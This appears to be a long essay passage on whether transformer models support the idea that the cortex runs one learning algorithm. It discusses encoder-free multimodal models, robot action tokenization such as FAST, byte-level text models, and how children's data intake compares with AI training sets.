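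The photograph, at 960 by 672 pixels, divides into 20 × 14 = 280 patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Each patch is a list of 6,912 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector of 3,840 numbers, then adds a code for the patch's row and column and rescales the result.

The recording consists of 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. A recording of *N* measurements gives ⌈*N*/640⌉ tokens, as *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes, so four seconds make 100 tokens of 40 milliseconds each. A second learned matrix turns each chunk of 640 measurements into a vector of 3,840 numbers. Leaving out the rescaling, the whole preparation of pictures and sound is

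$$x_{\text{patch}} = W_{\text{image}}\,p + c_{\text{row, column}}, \qquad x_{\text{chunk}} = W_{\text{sound}}\,a$$

where *p* is the list of colour values and *a* the list of pressure measurements.

The 400 vectors then enter a single stack of 48 layers in the order text, picture, sound. Within each layer, the same attention matrices and feed-forward network process all of them. In five layers out of six, a token can draw only on a limited stretch of the sequence, while in the sixth it can draw on everything before it. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every entry in the text vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

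Harwath and colleagues found that roughly the first 12 layers of the network process pictures and sound almost independently of each other and of the text. This division developed during training, without engineers building it in.

Without encoders, the 12B model scores 69.1 on a set of difficult questions about images. Two related models that have encoders score 52.6 with 4.5 billion effective parameters and 73.8 with 26 billion, so the 12B model does about as well as its size would lead one to expect. Speech is harder to judge. In Google's own tests of translating speech into English, the 12B model is about level with the 4.5-billion model, even though the network behind its input stage is nearly three times as large. Harwath and colleagues also report an independent test of English transcription in which it got 23.9% of words wrong, while two smaller related models with audio encoders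 got 11.8% and 11.1% wrong. One transformer can therefore learn to process speech from raw sound waves, but on this evidence it does so less accurately than a network with an audio encoder.

### From input to output in π0.7

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot's motors. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion parameters and does not take sound as input.

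Suppose a two-armed robot is peeling vegetables. Up to four cameras film the scene, including one on each wrist. A vision encoder converts the pictures into tokens and condenses up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart, so that they take up no more room than one frame. A single matrix multiplication turns the positions of the robot's joints into tokens. The written prompt contains the task and the current step, "pick up the peeler". It also has labels for speed, quality (set to the highest grade) and mistakes (set to none). During training, these labels marked which recordings were clumsy, so that the model could learn from them without imitating them by default.

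The prompt sometimes also includes images of what each camera should see once the current step has succeeded. Another model, which started as a 14-billion-parameter image generator, produces these images.

All these tokens go to a transformer of 4 billion parameters (including the vision encoder) that Google first trained on images and text. A second transformer of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the first one's internal activity to plan the movement. The action expert works on 50 tokens, one for each upcoming motor command. They start as random noise, and the expert refines them in five passes into a smooth movement. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands per second, so the plan covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new plan.

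The large transformer learns by predicting tokens, including coded versions of the robot's movements. The action expert instead learns to recover real movements from noise. The engineers also blocked the expert's errors from changing the large transformer's weights.

With this arrangement, π0.7 matched earlier models that the company had tuned separately for jobs such as making espresso, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did. In the most striking test, it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry training came from smaller robots, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues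 admit that the training data is so large that it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new. Long unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too difficult without step-by-step verbal instructions from a person.

Like Gato, π0.7 learned some of its skill from specialist models. Its training data included recordings of earlier models that had improved at single tasks by trial and error, and a version trained without recordings of earlier models did worse. This suggests that a skill may be easiest to acquire by practising it separately first, but not that each task needs its own architecture, since the specialists closely resembled π0.7 in design.

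Other robot models are also divided by modality. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that it calls unified but that has separate components for language with images, for video and for action. The action component started with the video component's weights and was then trained on robot recordings, so what the video component had learned about how scenes change over time carried over to movement. *Cosmos 3* (2026) covers text, video, sound and action in one family of models, and discusses designs in which the modalities share one sequence but each has some capacity reserved for it.

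### Where other designs do better

Some of the specialized systems that beat general ones are also transformers. When a dedicated vision encoder outperforms Gemma 4 12B, one transformer has usually beaten another, so the result shows the value of specialized training rather than of a different architecture. Architecture may matter more in the smaller Gemma 4 models, whose audio encoders combine attention with convolution. The convolution adds a bias towards neighbouring sounds, which may be part of the reason those models transcribe English better.

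Small datasets have been a weakness of the transformer from the beginning, which is why the Audio Spectrogram Transformer started with weights from a vision model. Using weights from a larger task is now the standard remedy, but it helps only if someone has already trained a model on something suitable.

Methods that use decision trees long worked best on tables of mixed data, such as patient records with ages, blood groups and yes-or-no answers. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer that takes in a whole table and predicts the missing answers in one pass. They had trained it on millions of artificial tables, and it outperformed carefully tuned tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. However, they did adapt the architecture to tables by making its attention step work along both rows and columns.

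Forecasting followed a similar course. In 2022 Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed that a one-layer linear model could predict quantities such as electricity use and road traffic better than several elaborate transformers. Transformers that cut the series into patches, as the Vision Transformer does with pictures, then outperformed the linear models on many of the same tests. Plain transformers have worked less well in genomics, because attention requires a great deal of computation on sequences as long as a genome. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, can process a million letters at once and uses mainly convolutions, with attention in only some layers.

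These exceptions have limited relevance to the comparison with the cortex, because no area of the cortex forecasts electricity use or reads DNA. For sight, sound, language and movement, the transformer block works well enough that engineers no longer need to invent a new kind of network for each. The systems differ much more in what they share beyond this block. The table compares them by the senses of "the same" that bear on cortical uniformity. The Vision Transformer and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer appear together because each handles only one modality.

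| System | Block design | Training rule | Objective | Input processing | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer and Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Same | Same | Similar: both learn to assign labels | Patches in both, but sound first becomes a spectrogram | Separate, though the audio model starts from image weights |
| Gato | Same, after a small convolutional stage for images | Same | Same for text and actions; no prediction of images | Different | Shared |
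| Gemma 4 12B | Same | Same | Same: predict text, whatever the input | Different, but only one matrix each for images and sound | Shared, apart from the input stage |
| Apertus 1.5 | Same | Same | Same: predict the next code in any modality | Different tokenizers | Shared |
| Qwen3.8-Omni | Shared core with attention and recurrent layers; different encoders | Same | Partly different: encoders have their own earlier training | Different | Shared core, separate encoders |
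| π0.7 | Transformers throughout | Same | Different for the action expert | Different | Shared for images and text, separate for action |

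## How much is still built separately for each modality?

In the systems compared so far, pictures, sound, words and movements reach the shared network by different routes, and engineers designed most of them. Ng complained in 2013 that people in each field had to devise their own features before any learning could start, and a critic can reasonably object that they still do. People cut images into patches because they knew that neighbouring pixels belong together, turned sound into spectrograms because they knew about pitch, and built vocabularies of word pieces. On this view, the transformer looks general only because people put every problem into a convenient form before giving it to the network.

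One way to test the objection is to remove the parts engineers designed for each modality. If the network then fails, those parts were essential. If it still succeeds but needs more computing power, they mainly saved time and money.

### Pictures, sound and text before they reach the network

*Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Vision Transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives a picture of 224 × 224 pixels about as many vectors as a language model would give a text of 196 words. The uncompressed picture takes up about 147 kilobytes and the text about 1.15, so each image vector has to represent over a hundred times as much raw data. Patches also build in a bias, because the network treats neighbouring pixels in a patch as a unit before it has learned anything. The 256 pixels of one patch go through the same matrix together, whereas pixels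 in different patches can affect each other only through attention.

Speech systems usually build some knowledge of human hearing into their spectrograms by spacing the frequencies on the mel scale, which psychologists derived from listeners' judgements of pitch.

Most text tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and makes that pair a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If "low", "lower" and "slow" are common, "l" and "o" may merge first, and then "lo" and "w". The procedure needs no grammar rules, but the vocabulary is fixed before the language model starts to learn, and the model doesn't directly receive the letters inside a token.

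Position codes differ too. A word needs one number for its place in the sequence, an image patch needs two, and a piece of video needs a third for time. Yet a vision model loses little accuracy without them. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), Nguyen, Assran and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It named the right category for 82.8% of new pictures with position codes and 81.2% without them. They then kept the position codes but moved nearly all the pixels to new places before cutting the patches, using the same rearrangement for every picture. Accuracy fell to 57.6%. Most of the built-in knowledge about space evidently comes from cutting the image into patches.

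### Robot movements: why simple tokens failed

Engineers have had more trouble finding a good input format for movement than for any other modality. The obvious method, binning, divides each joint's range into 256 steps and records one token per joint at each moment. A two-armed robot that has 14 controlled dimensions and receives 50 commands per second needs 700 tokens (14 × 50) per second of movement.

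Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, showed that a high sampling rate causes another problem besides long sequences. They trained a small transformer to predict a smooth curve through four given points, sampled at anywhere from 25 to 800 steps. The curve was equally complex each time, but the error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the network just repeated its first value. At a high rate, each value is almost identical to the one before, so a network that predicts the next token can do very well by copying, and learning where the curve goes lowers its training error only slightly.

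Their remedy, FAST, compresses the movement first. It rescales each joint's values to run from about −1 to 1, then describes one second of movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, by the same discrete cosine transform that JPEG uses for pictures. For *N* values *a*<sub>0</sub> to *a*<sub>*N*−1</sub>, the strength of wave *k* is

$$C_k = s_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} a_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}\right), \qquad s_0=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}},\quad s_k=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\ \text{ for } k>0$$

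Suppose a joint moves steadily through four values, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The formula gives 1.00, −0.45, 0 and −0.03. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 10, −4, 0 and 0, so two numbers describe the whole movement. Reversing the steps gives 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76, close to the original values. With 50 values instead of four, far more of the numbers are zero. FAST lists the numbers for the slow waves of all the joints first, then uses byte-pair encoding, a method developed for text, to merge common combinations and runs of zeros.

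| Task | Commands per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple one-armed tasks | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Clearing a table | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a shirt with two arms | 50 | 700 | 53 |

With binning, the robots made no progress in clearing the table or folding the shirt. With FAST, the same kind of transformer learned both tasks. Trained on a large mixture of robot data, it matched π0, an earlier model with a separate action expert, in a fifth of the training time. But it took about 750 milliseconds to plan a second of movement, compared with 100 for π0.

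This is the best evidence for the critics so far. The network, the training rule and the recordings stayed the same, and changing the format turned failure into success. But the format contains little knowledge about robots. Pertsch and colleagues argue that any sufficiently effective compression would help. One version of their tokenizer, fitted to a million short recordings from many kinds of robot, worked nearly as well as versions fitted to a single dataset. The cosine transform does assume that movements are smooth, but methods for compressing photographs make a similar assumption about images.

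Engineers have not settled on this format either. *FASTer* (2025) replaces the fixed transform with a neural network that learns codes for movements. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several more tokenizers of this kind and adds one that learns codes whose order reflects how physically similar the movements are.

### One objective with three sets of instructions

Baevski, Hsu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tried to train networks for images, speech and text in the same way. *data2vec* says that leading theories of the biology of learning imply that people learn to understand what they see much as they learn language, and the group wanted a method with the same property.

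Data2vec hides part of the input and trains a network to fill the gap. Earlier systems of this type predicted something specific to the modality, such as a missing word. In data2vec, a "teacher" copy of the network processes the complete input, while the learner receives the input with gaps and predicts the teacher's internal activity at the missing places. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the learner's. Because the target is the network's own activity, the same objective works for pixels, sound and words.

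The smaller of the two image networks reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.0% for the best earlier system that used a single model of that size, and the speech and text networks also beat comparable systems. But Baevski and colleagues trained a separate network for each modality, and much of the rest of the method also differed between modalities.

| | Images | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
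| Input stage | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels, one matrix | Seven convolutional layers on the sound wave | Vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces |
| Share of input hidden | 60%, in blocks | About 49%, in stretches | 15%, mostly scattered |
| Teacher layers averaged for the target | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Penalty for large errors | Grows in proportion | Grows with the square | Grows in proportion |

Most of these differences are hyperparameters, which Byrnes's version of cortical uniformity allows to vary from area to area. The seven convolutional layers are an exception because they form a small network with its own design, and only speech has such a network.

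Kaiming He and colleagues at Meta found in 2021 that networks learn well from images with as much as 75% of the patches hidden, whereas language researchers had long hidden 15% of the words. The Meta team attributed the difference to repetition within images. A network can guess one missing patch from its neighbours without recognizing anything, so the gaps have to be large before the exercise teaches it about objects. A missing word is already hard to guess. The difference is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Alexander Wettig and colleagues reported in 2022 that large text networks learn better with 40% of the words hidden than with 15%.

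Redundancy also explains why binning failed for robots and why images need fewer vectors than they have pixels. Much of what engineers do for each modality therefore has the same purpose: to remove or work around repetition so that each prediction requires some learning. A single rule might do this for every modality if it could measure the repetition itself.

### Pictures without patches

With one token for each pixel of a 224 × 224 picture, a standard transformer would have to make 50,176 × 50,176, or about 2.5 billion, comparisons per attention operation. Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, found a way around this. Their network keeps a working set of 512 vectors and lets these, but not the pixels, send out queries. The pixels supply only keys and values, so the comparisons number 50,176 × 512, or about 26 million. The 512 vectors then exchange information among themselves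 through ordinary transformer layers before they query the pixels again. With *M* inputs, *N* working vectors and *L* layers, the work grows as

$$MN + LN^2$$

so making the network deeper costs no more for a large picture than for a small one.

Jaegle and colleagues tested how much the Perceiver, a Vision Transformer and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, each depended on the layout of an image. They shuffled the pixels in the same way for every picture.

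| Network | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary pixels | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| Vision Transformer | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Perceiver | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Perceiver with learned position codes | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The first filters of ResNet-50 process squares of 7 × 7 pixels, which after the shuffle contain pixels from all over the picture. The Perceiver has no such filters, so the order of its inputs makes no difference, as with the digit network in the first section.

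The 78.0% is less impressive than it looks, because Jaegle and colleagues attached the position codes before they shuffled the pixels. Each pixel still carried a label with its original row and column, so the Perceiver did not have to learn that pictures are two-dimensional. The last row of the table is a harder test. There the position codes started as random numbers, so the network had to learn which pixels belong together, and it scored about seven points lower. Part of that gap may be due to a simpler network, because training with learned codes was unstable and the researchers had to use a version that queries the pixels once instead of eight times.

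The same design handled sound with little change. It recognized the sources of sounds about as well from raw sound waves as from spectrograms (38.3 and 38.4 on the usual scale), although the researchers first cut the waves into short segments. For video they went back to small patches. They acknowledge that they also kept modality-specific position codes and ways of varying the training examples, such as cropping and recolouring pictures. On 3D shapes the Perceiver scored 85.7%, well above the other general networks but below the 91.9% of a network designed for shapes.

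Nguyen and colleagues went further and gave an ordinary transformer single pixels, with position codes that it had to learn. It classified 86.4% of 32 × 32 pixel images correctly, compared with 83.7% for the same network with 2 × 2 patches. It also did slightly better on shrunken ImageNet images. This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn the layout of an image from examples, without patches.

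Their other experiments show why engineers still use patches. With a limit of 196 tokens, a network that reads single pixels can process a picture of only 14 × 14 pixels, and it does worst in that comparison. Patches let the network process a larger picture with the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues used all 50,176 pixels of a standard picture as separate tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.6%, though patches of 8 × 8 were enough for about two thirds of the gain. Attention over so many tokens would have taken too much computation, so they replaced the transformer with Mamba layers, which pass a memory of fixed size along the sequence.

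### Text without a vocabulary, and models without encoders

A computer stores text as bytes, one for each English letter and three for a Chinese character. A transformer that reads single bytes needs no vocabulary of word pieces, but it has several times as many steps to compute. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compared the two approaches on seven tests of language and common sense. An ordinary transformer with word pieces averaged 53.3%, while a plain byte transformer with the same computing budget averaged 44.1%, partly because it had to be much smaller to stay within that budget.

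Two newer designs close this gap by grouping the bytes as they read. The first is the Byte Latent Transformer from Meta, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) describe in *Byte Latent Transformer*. A small language model first estimates how uncertain each next byte is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

where *v* runs over the possible bytes. Wherever *H* rises above a threshold, a new group begins. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once the "M" is there the rest of "Mozart" is easy. The large transformer then runs once per group instead of once per byte, so it spends its effort on the hard choices. At 8 billion parameters and equal training compute, this model averaged 61.1% on seven tests, against 60.0% for the same kind of model with the Llama 3 vocabulary. It was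 also far better at spelling, with 99.9% against 1.1%, because it can see the letters.

Pagnoni and colleagues had to add a second model, trained separately, to find the boundaries, and large tables of vectors for common runs of three to eight bytes. They also say their software may run more slowly than one would expect from the number of calculations.

Hwang and colleagues object that a separate boundary model is still a modality-specific part. In their own design, H-Net, the network learns where to cut while it learns everything else. It turns each byte's vector into a query *q* and a key *k*, and compares each query with the key of the previous byte:

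$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

When *p* is at least 0.5, meaning the two vectors are at right angles or point further apart, the network starts a new chunk. With a single stage of chunking, it put most of its boundaries at the spaces, although it was trained without word labels. A version with two stages, which groups the chunks again, averaged 58.2%, compared with 55.5% for a word-piece transformer that used the same amount of computation. The advantage was larger for Chinese, which is written without spaces. On DNA, H-Net needed less than a third of the data that networks without chunking needed to do equally well.

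H-Net is good evidence against the claim that engineers have to segment each signal by hand, since one rule produced useful units in English, Chinese, computer code and DNA. But its designers still set a target for the average chunk length, and removing the tokenizer again meant adding a second kind of layer, because Mamba layers read and wrote the bytes better than transformer layers did.

The largest part built specifically for images is usually a trained encoder. Gemma 4 12B has no such encoder, which reduces its performance slightly on images and more on speech. Earlier vision-language models without an image encoder needed more support for images. EVE, which Haiwen Diao and colleagues built in 2024, was trained partly to imitate the output of an existing encoder. In the 2025 version, the team gave images and text separate attention matrices and feed-forward networks inside the main model,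 because the two had interfered with each other.

### When separate weights help

Mixture-of-Transformers, a design that Weixin Liang, Lili Yu and colleagues published in 2024, uses separate query, key and value matrices and separate feed-forward networks for text, images and speech. All the tokens still share one attention step, so the model can use a picture when it processes a word. In a model with 7 billion parameters that produces text and images, this design matched an ordinary transformer's performance using 55.8% of the training computation. When the researchers added speech, it matched the ordinary model's performance on speech using 37.2%.

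In 2025, Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to measure how performance improves with model size and data when a network learns from images and text together from the start. Models without a separate image encoder did as well as models with one, and better at small sizes. Models that selected among several feed-forward blocks for each token did better still, and many of the blocks came to specialize in one modality.

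These findings are evidence against the idea that one set of weights will serve every signal equally well. They don't count against cortical uniformity, which allows each area its own weights. A Mixture-of-Transformers is closer to a uniform cortex than Gato is, because each modality gets its own weights in a block of the same design, trained by the same rule, with connections between the blocks. Liang and colleagues decided in advance which weights would serve which modality, as the brain's long-range wiring does, whereas in the Apple models the division developed during learning.

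### The brain prepares its signals too

Defenders of the comparison reply that the cortex never receives raw signals either. The human retina has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, and circuits in the retina compress the image, largely by signalling differences between neighbouring points. In the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, high notes vibrate one end of a membrane and low notes the other, so the auditory nerve carries something like a spectrogram. The thalamus then relays both kinds of signal to the cortex and adjusts their strength.

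This reply works well for patches and spectrograms. The single matrices in Gemma 4 12B are much simpler than a retina.

The comparison with sense organs works less well for trained encoders. A large vision encoder has learned to recognize objects, which in a brain is the job of the visual cortex rather than the eye. The encoder is better understood as another cortical area with its own weights, and since it is usually a transformer, it then fits the hypothesis that all areas run one algorithm. No sense organ corresponds to a vocabulary of word pieces either. Speech reaches a child as a nearly continuous stream, and the child has to find the words in it, which is closer to what H-Net does. On the output side, most commands from the motor cortex pass through circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord that help turn them into muscle activity, but nobody has shown that these circuits solve the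 problem that FAST solves.

The cortex also gets help from the wiring that connects it to the sense organs. During development, chemical gradients guide nerve fibres so that neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the thalamus and then in the cortex. Neural activity refines these maps. In the auditory pathway, neighbouring points respond to similar frequencies. A patch of cortex therefore receives related inputs, much as a Vision Transformer receives a patch of neighbouring pixels. Jaegle and colleagues compare their position codes with these maps, in which the place where a fibre ends indicates where its signal came from.

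Anyone who uses this reply concedes that evolution has built in a different sense organ for each modality, and an ordered map with one main dimension for sound and two for sight. That is compatible with both cortical uniformity and learning from scratch, which allow an innate wiring plan. But it changes what success in AI can support, because claim *G* in the earlier calculation, that a simple general learner can acquire human skills under the brain's conditions, now has to assume that the learner receives well-ordered signals. A cortex with scrambled inputs might learn much less.

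The pixel experiments don't settle how much the cortex needs built separately for each modality. Nguyen and colleagues' network could learn the layout of a picture from scratch, but it compared every pixel with every other, whereas most connections in the cortex are short. If two related signals arrived far apart in the cortex, few cells would receive both, so the arrangement of the inputs probably matters more in a cortex than in a transformer.

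The transformer gets more help than the cortex in another respect, because it applies the same weights to every patch or pixel. It can immediately use what it learns about edges in one corner of a picture in all the others. Nguyen and colleagues kept this feature even in their single-pixel network, and they suspect that its loss explains much of the damage when they shuffled the pixels before cutting patches. Neurons in different parts of the visual cortex can't copy one another's synapses, so each part has to learn about edges from its own portion of the visual field, unless spontaneous activity before birth or the genome has given it a start.

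## Does the need for huge data undo the comparison with the brain?

Engineers train transformers on far more text and far more pictures than any child encounters, even though using the same weights for every patch ought to save data. Current language models typically learn from trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), and no child hears even a thousandth of that number.

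Success with the internet's data neither proves nor disproves claim *G*, that a simple general learner can acquire human skills under the brain's conditions, because those conditions include learning from only as much data as a child gets. To disprove *G*, someone would have to train general learners on that much data and find that they all fail.

### Bias as a substitute for data

A Vision Transformer lacks a convolutional network's bias towards local patterns, so it has to learn from examples how its patches relate to each other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how much of a disadvantage this is by training networks on three collections of labelled pictures and then testing them on ImageNet.

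| Training pictures | Accuracy, smaller transformer | Accuracy, larger transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on 1.3 million pictures, convolutional networks beat both transformers, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. With the bigger collections, the transformers overtook the convolutional networks. The team also compared a small transformer with a convolutional network that took about as much computing, training both on random parts of the largest collection. The transformer did much worse with 9 million pictures but better with 90 million or more.

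These numbers gave the Vision Transformer its reputation for needing huge data, but they are from 2020 and partly reflect how people trained it then. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained the same smaller transformer on ImageNet alone and reached 81.8%, mainly by varying the pictures through cropping, changing colours and blending two into one. In 2021 Andreas Steiner and colleagues at Google found that a similar recipe, with more computing, could make up for having a tenth as many pictures. Other researchers have trained Vision Transformers from scratch on 2,040 photographs of flowers. The Vision Transformer's advantage on very large datasets has shrunk too. In 2023 a DeepMind group reported that convolutional networks trained on billions of pictures match Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.

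The new recipes still needed bias. An engineer who crops a photograph of a cat and keeps the label "cat" teaches the network that an object stays the same when part of it is out of view. This knowledge about pictures used to be in the architecture and is now in the training data. Animals get something similar just by moving their heads.

If the cortex learns from little data, it presumably has strong biases, but these could be the same in every area. A bias towards combining signals that arrive close together would help with sight, touch and sound, and every area could have this bias if its connections were mostly short.

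### Counting the data in a childhood

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023). At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard 20 to 70 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb for English is three quarters of a word per token, which makes that about 27 trillion words. This is 390,000 to 1.35 million times as many as the child has heard.

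Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came to the opposite conclusion in 2024 by counting what the eyes send to the brain. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he assumed that each carries 10 bytes per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

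LeCun compared the child's intake with the training data of a language model, which he put at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. By his count, the child had taken in about 50 times as much. In later talks he assumed only one byte per fibre per second, which reduces the child's total to a tenth of his earlier figure.

Another option is to count occasions for learning. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, cite an estimate that the visual system learns from a new input about every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a newborn awake for half the day would get about 430,000 images on its first day and pass the size of ImageNet on its fourth day.

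| Unit | Child | AI system | Who has more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 20–70 million by age ten | 27 trillion (Qwen3) | The model, by 390,000 to 1.35 million times |
| Bytes, at 10 per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> by age four | 7.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> (Qwen3) | The child, by 16 times |
| Bytes, at 1 per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> by age four | 7.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> (Qwen3) | The child, by 1.6 times |
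| Images, at 10 per second | 576 million by age four | 303 million (largest collection for the Vision Transformer) | The child, by 1.9 times |

So the verdict depends almost entirely on the unit used to measure the data, and no unit is right for every purpose. Most of the images a child sees are nearly identical to the one before, unlike the photographs in a training set. LeCun answers that a learner without labels depends on this redundancy, because it learns by predicting one part of its input from another. That is true up to a point, but a network can learn very little from a highly redundant signal, as the curve-predicting network did when it just repeated its first value. Text is much less redundant because its writers have already done the seeing and thinking. A sentence about a fire, for example, records only what the writer considered worth mentioning.

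LeCun's calculation is a good answer to the claim that children learn about the world from hardly any data, but it doesn't explain well how they learn to talk from so few words. Blind children receive almost none of the visual data he counted, yet Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in a 1985 study that blind children's language develops much as sighted children's does, after a somewhat late start.

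Comparing word counts is unfair in a different way, because a commercial language model also learns law, programming and dozens of languages. It takes an experiment to find out how much of the text it needed for ordinary English, since the size of its training set doesn't show this.

### Language from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits each language model's training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The larger limit is generous compared with what a child hears, since at the rates above a child needs between 14 and 50 years to hear 100 million words.

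Many of the tests use pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first year's winners beat Llama 2, which had trained on about two trillion tokens, on the competition's overall evaluation. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, is a 12-layer transformer that learns to predict the next word and to fill gaps. It chose correctly in about 86% of the pairs on the main grammar test, where individual people get about 89%. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it got just under 60%, where guessing gets 50%.

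*BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models of this size also learn a wide range of grammatical constructions, including some that look the same on the surface. The models are less reliable with questions like "What did you say the dog chased?", in which "what" belongs with a verb much later in the sentence.

The early winners had an unnatural advantage because they could be trained on the same text many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a model's score and the amount of computing used to train it. The organisers therefore limited training in 2025 to about ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries still beat the previous year's winning method. The best entries changed the architecture or the training objective. Ordering the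 training material, for example from easy to hard, was the most popular approach but not the most effective.

The organisers also wanted to test whether the models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, as large language models do. They dropped the test because this ability does not emerge reliably from so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A six-year-old, who has heard perhaps 40 million words at most, can learn a new game from a few examples.

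Adding pictures has not helped the models so far, though we would expect it to if children need so few words because they can also see what people are talking about. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models for text with images, and such models were still hard to train in 2025. The design of the test may be part of the reason, since the pictures come with written captions, which are quite different from what a parent says to a toddler.

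The training text is not very childlike either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first year's collections resembled what children hear or read. In the 2025 collection, speech to children makes up 29 million of the 100 million words, while film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English together make up 35 million. The model receives all of it as text, so it never has to find words in a stream of sound. The models also learned only English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a category for English, Dutch and Chinese, which will show how far the winning methods depend on one language.

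BabyLM weakens the claim that a general network needs internet-scale text to learn grammar. It is much weaker evidence against the same claim about knowledge and flexible learning, where models trained on as many words as a child hears are still far behind the child.

### Vision and words from one child's camera

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life, contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to match each utterance with what the camera was filming at that moment.

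In the test, the network had to pick which of four frames from the same child's video matched a word such as "ball". It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, got 66.7%. The network's score fell to about 35% on photographs from another source, which showed objects on plain backgrounds. The main test covered only 22 words, nearly all of them nouns, and the experimenters had supplied the transcripts. The network's image-processing part was convolutional, so the experiment supports the general idea of learning from a child's data better than it supports the transformer.

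Emin Orhan and Lake (2024) trained several kinds of network, including Vision Transformers, on 200 hours of head-camera video from one child, recorded over two years. The training used no language or labels. The best reached on average 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The networks learned broad categories of objects and could roughly locate objects in a scene, but they were worse at fine detail. Video from two other children gave very similar results.

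A 30% shortfall could mean that the learner is worse than a child's brain or that 200 hours is too little. In 2023, Orhan tried to distinguish these explanations by training Vision Transformers of various sizes on up to 5,000 hours of similar video. Extending the trend, he estimated that a transformer with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 hours of sharper video, would recognize objects about as well as people do. A five-year-old has been awake for about that long, but the estimate extrapolates to four times as much video as he had used. Bria Long and colleagues (2024) had less encouraging results. They collected 493 hours of high-quality video from many young children and found that networks improved with more of it but remained well behind networks trained on selected photographs.

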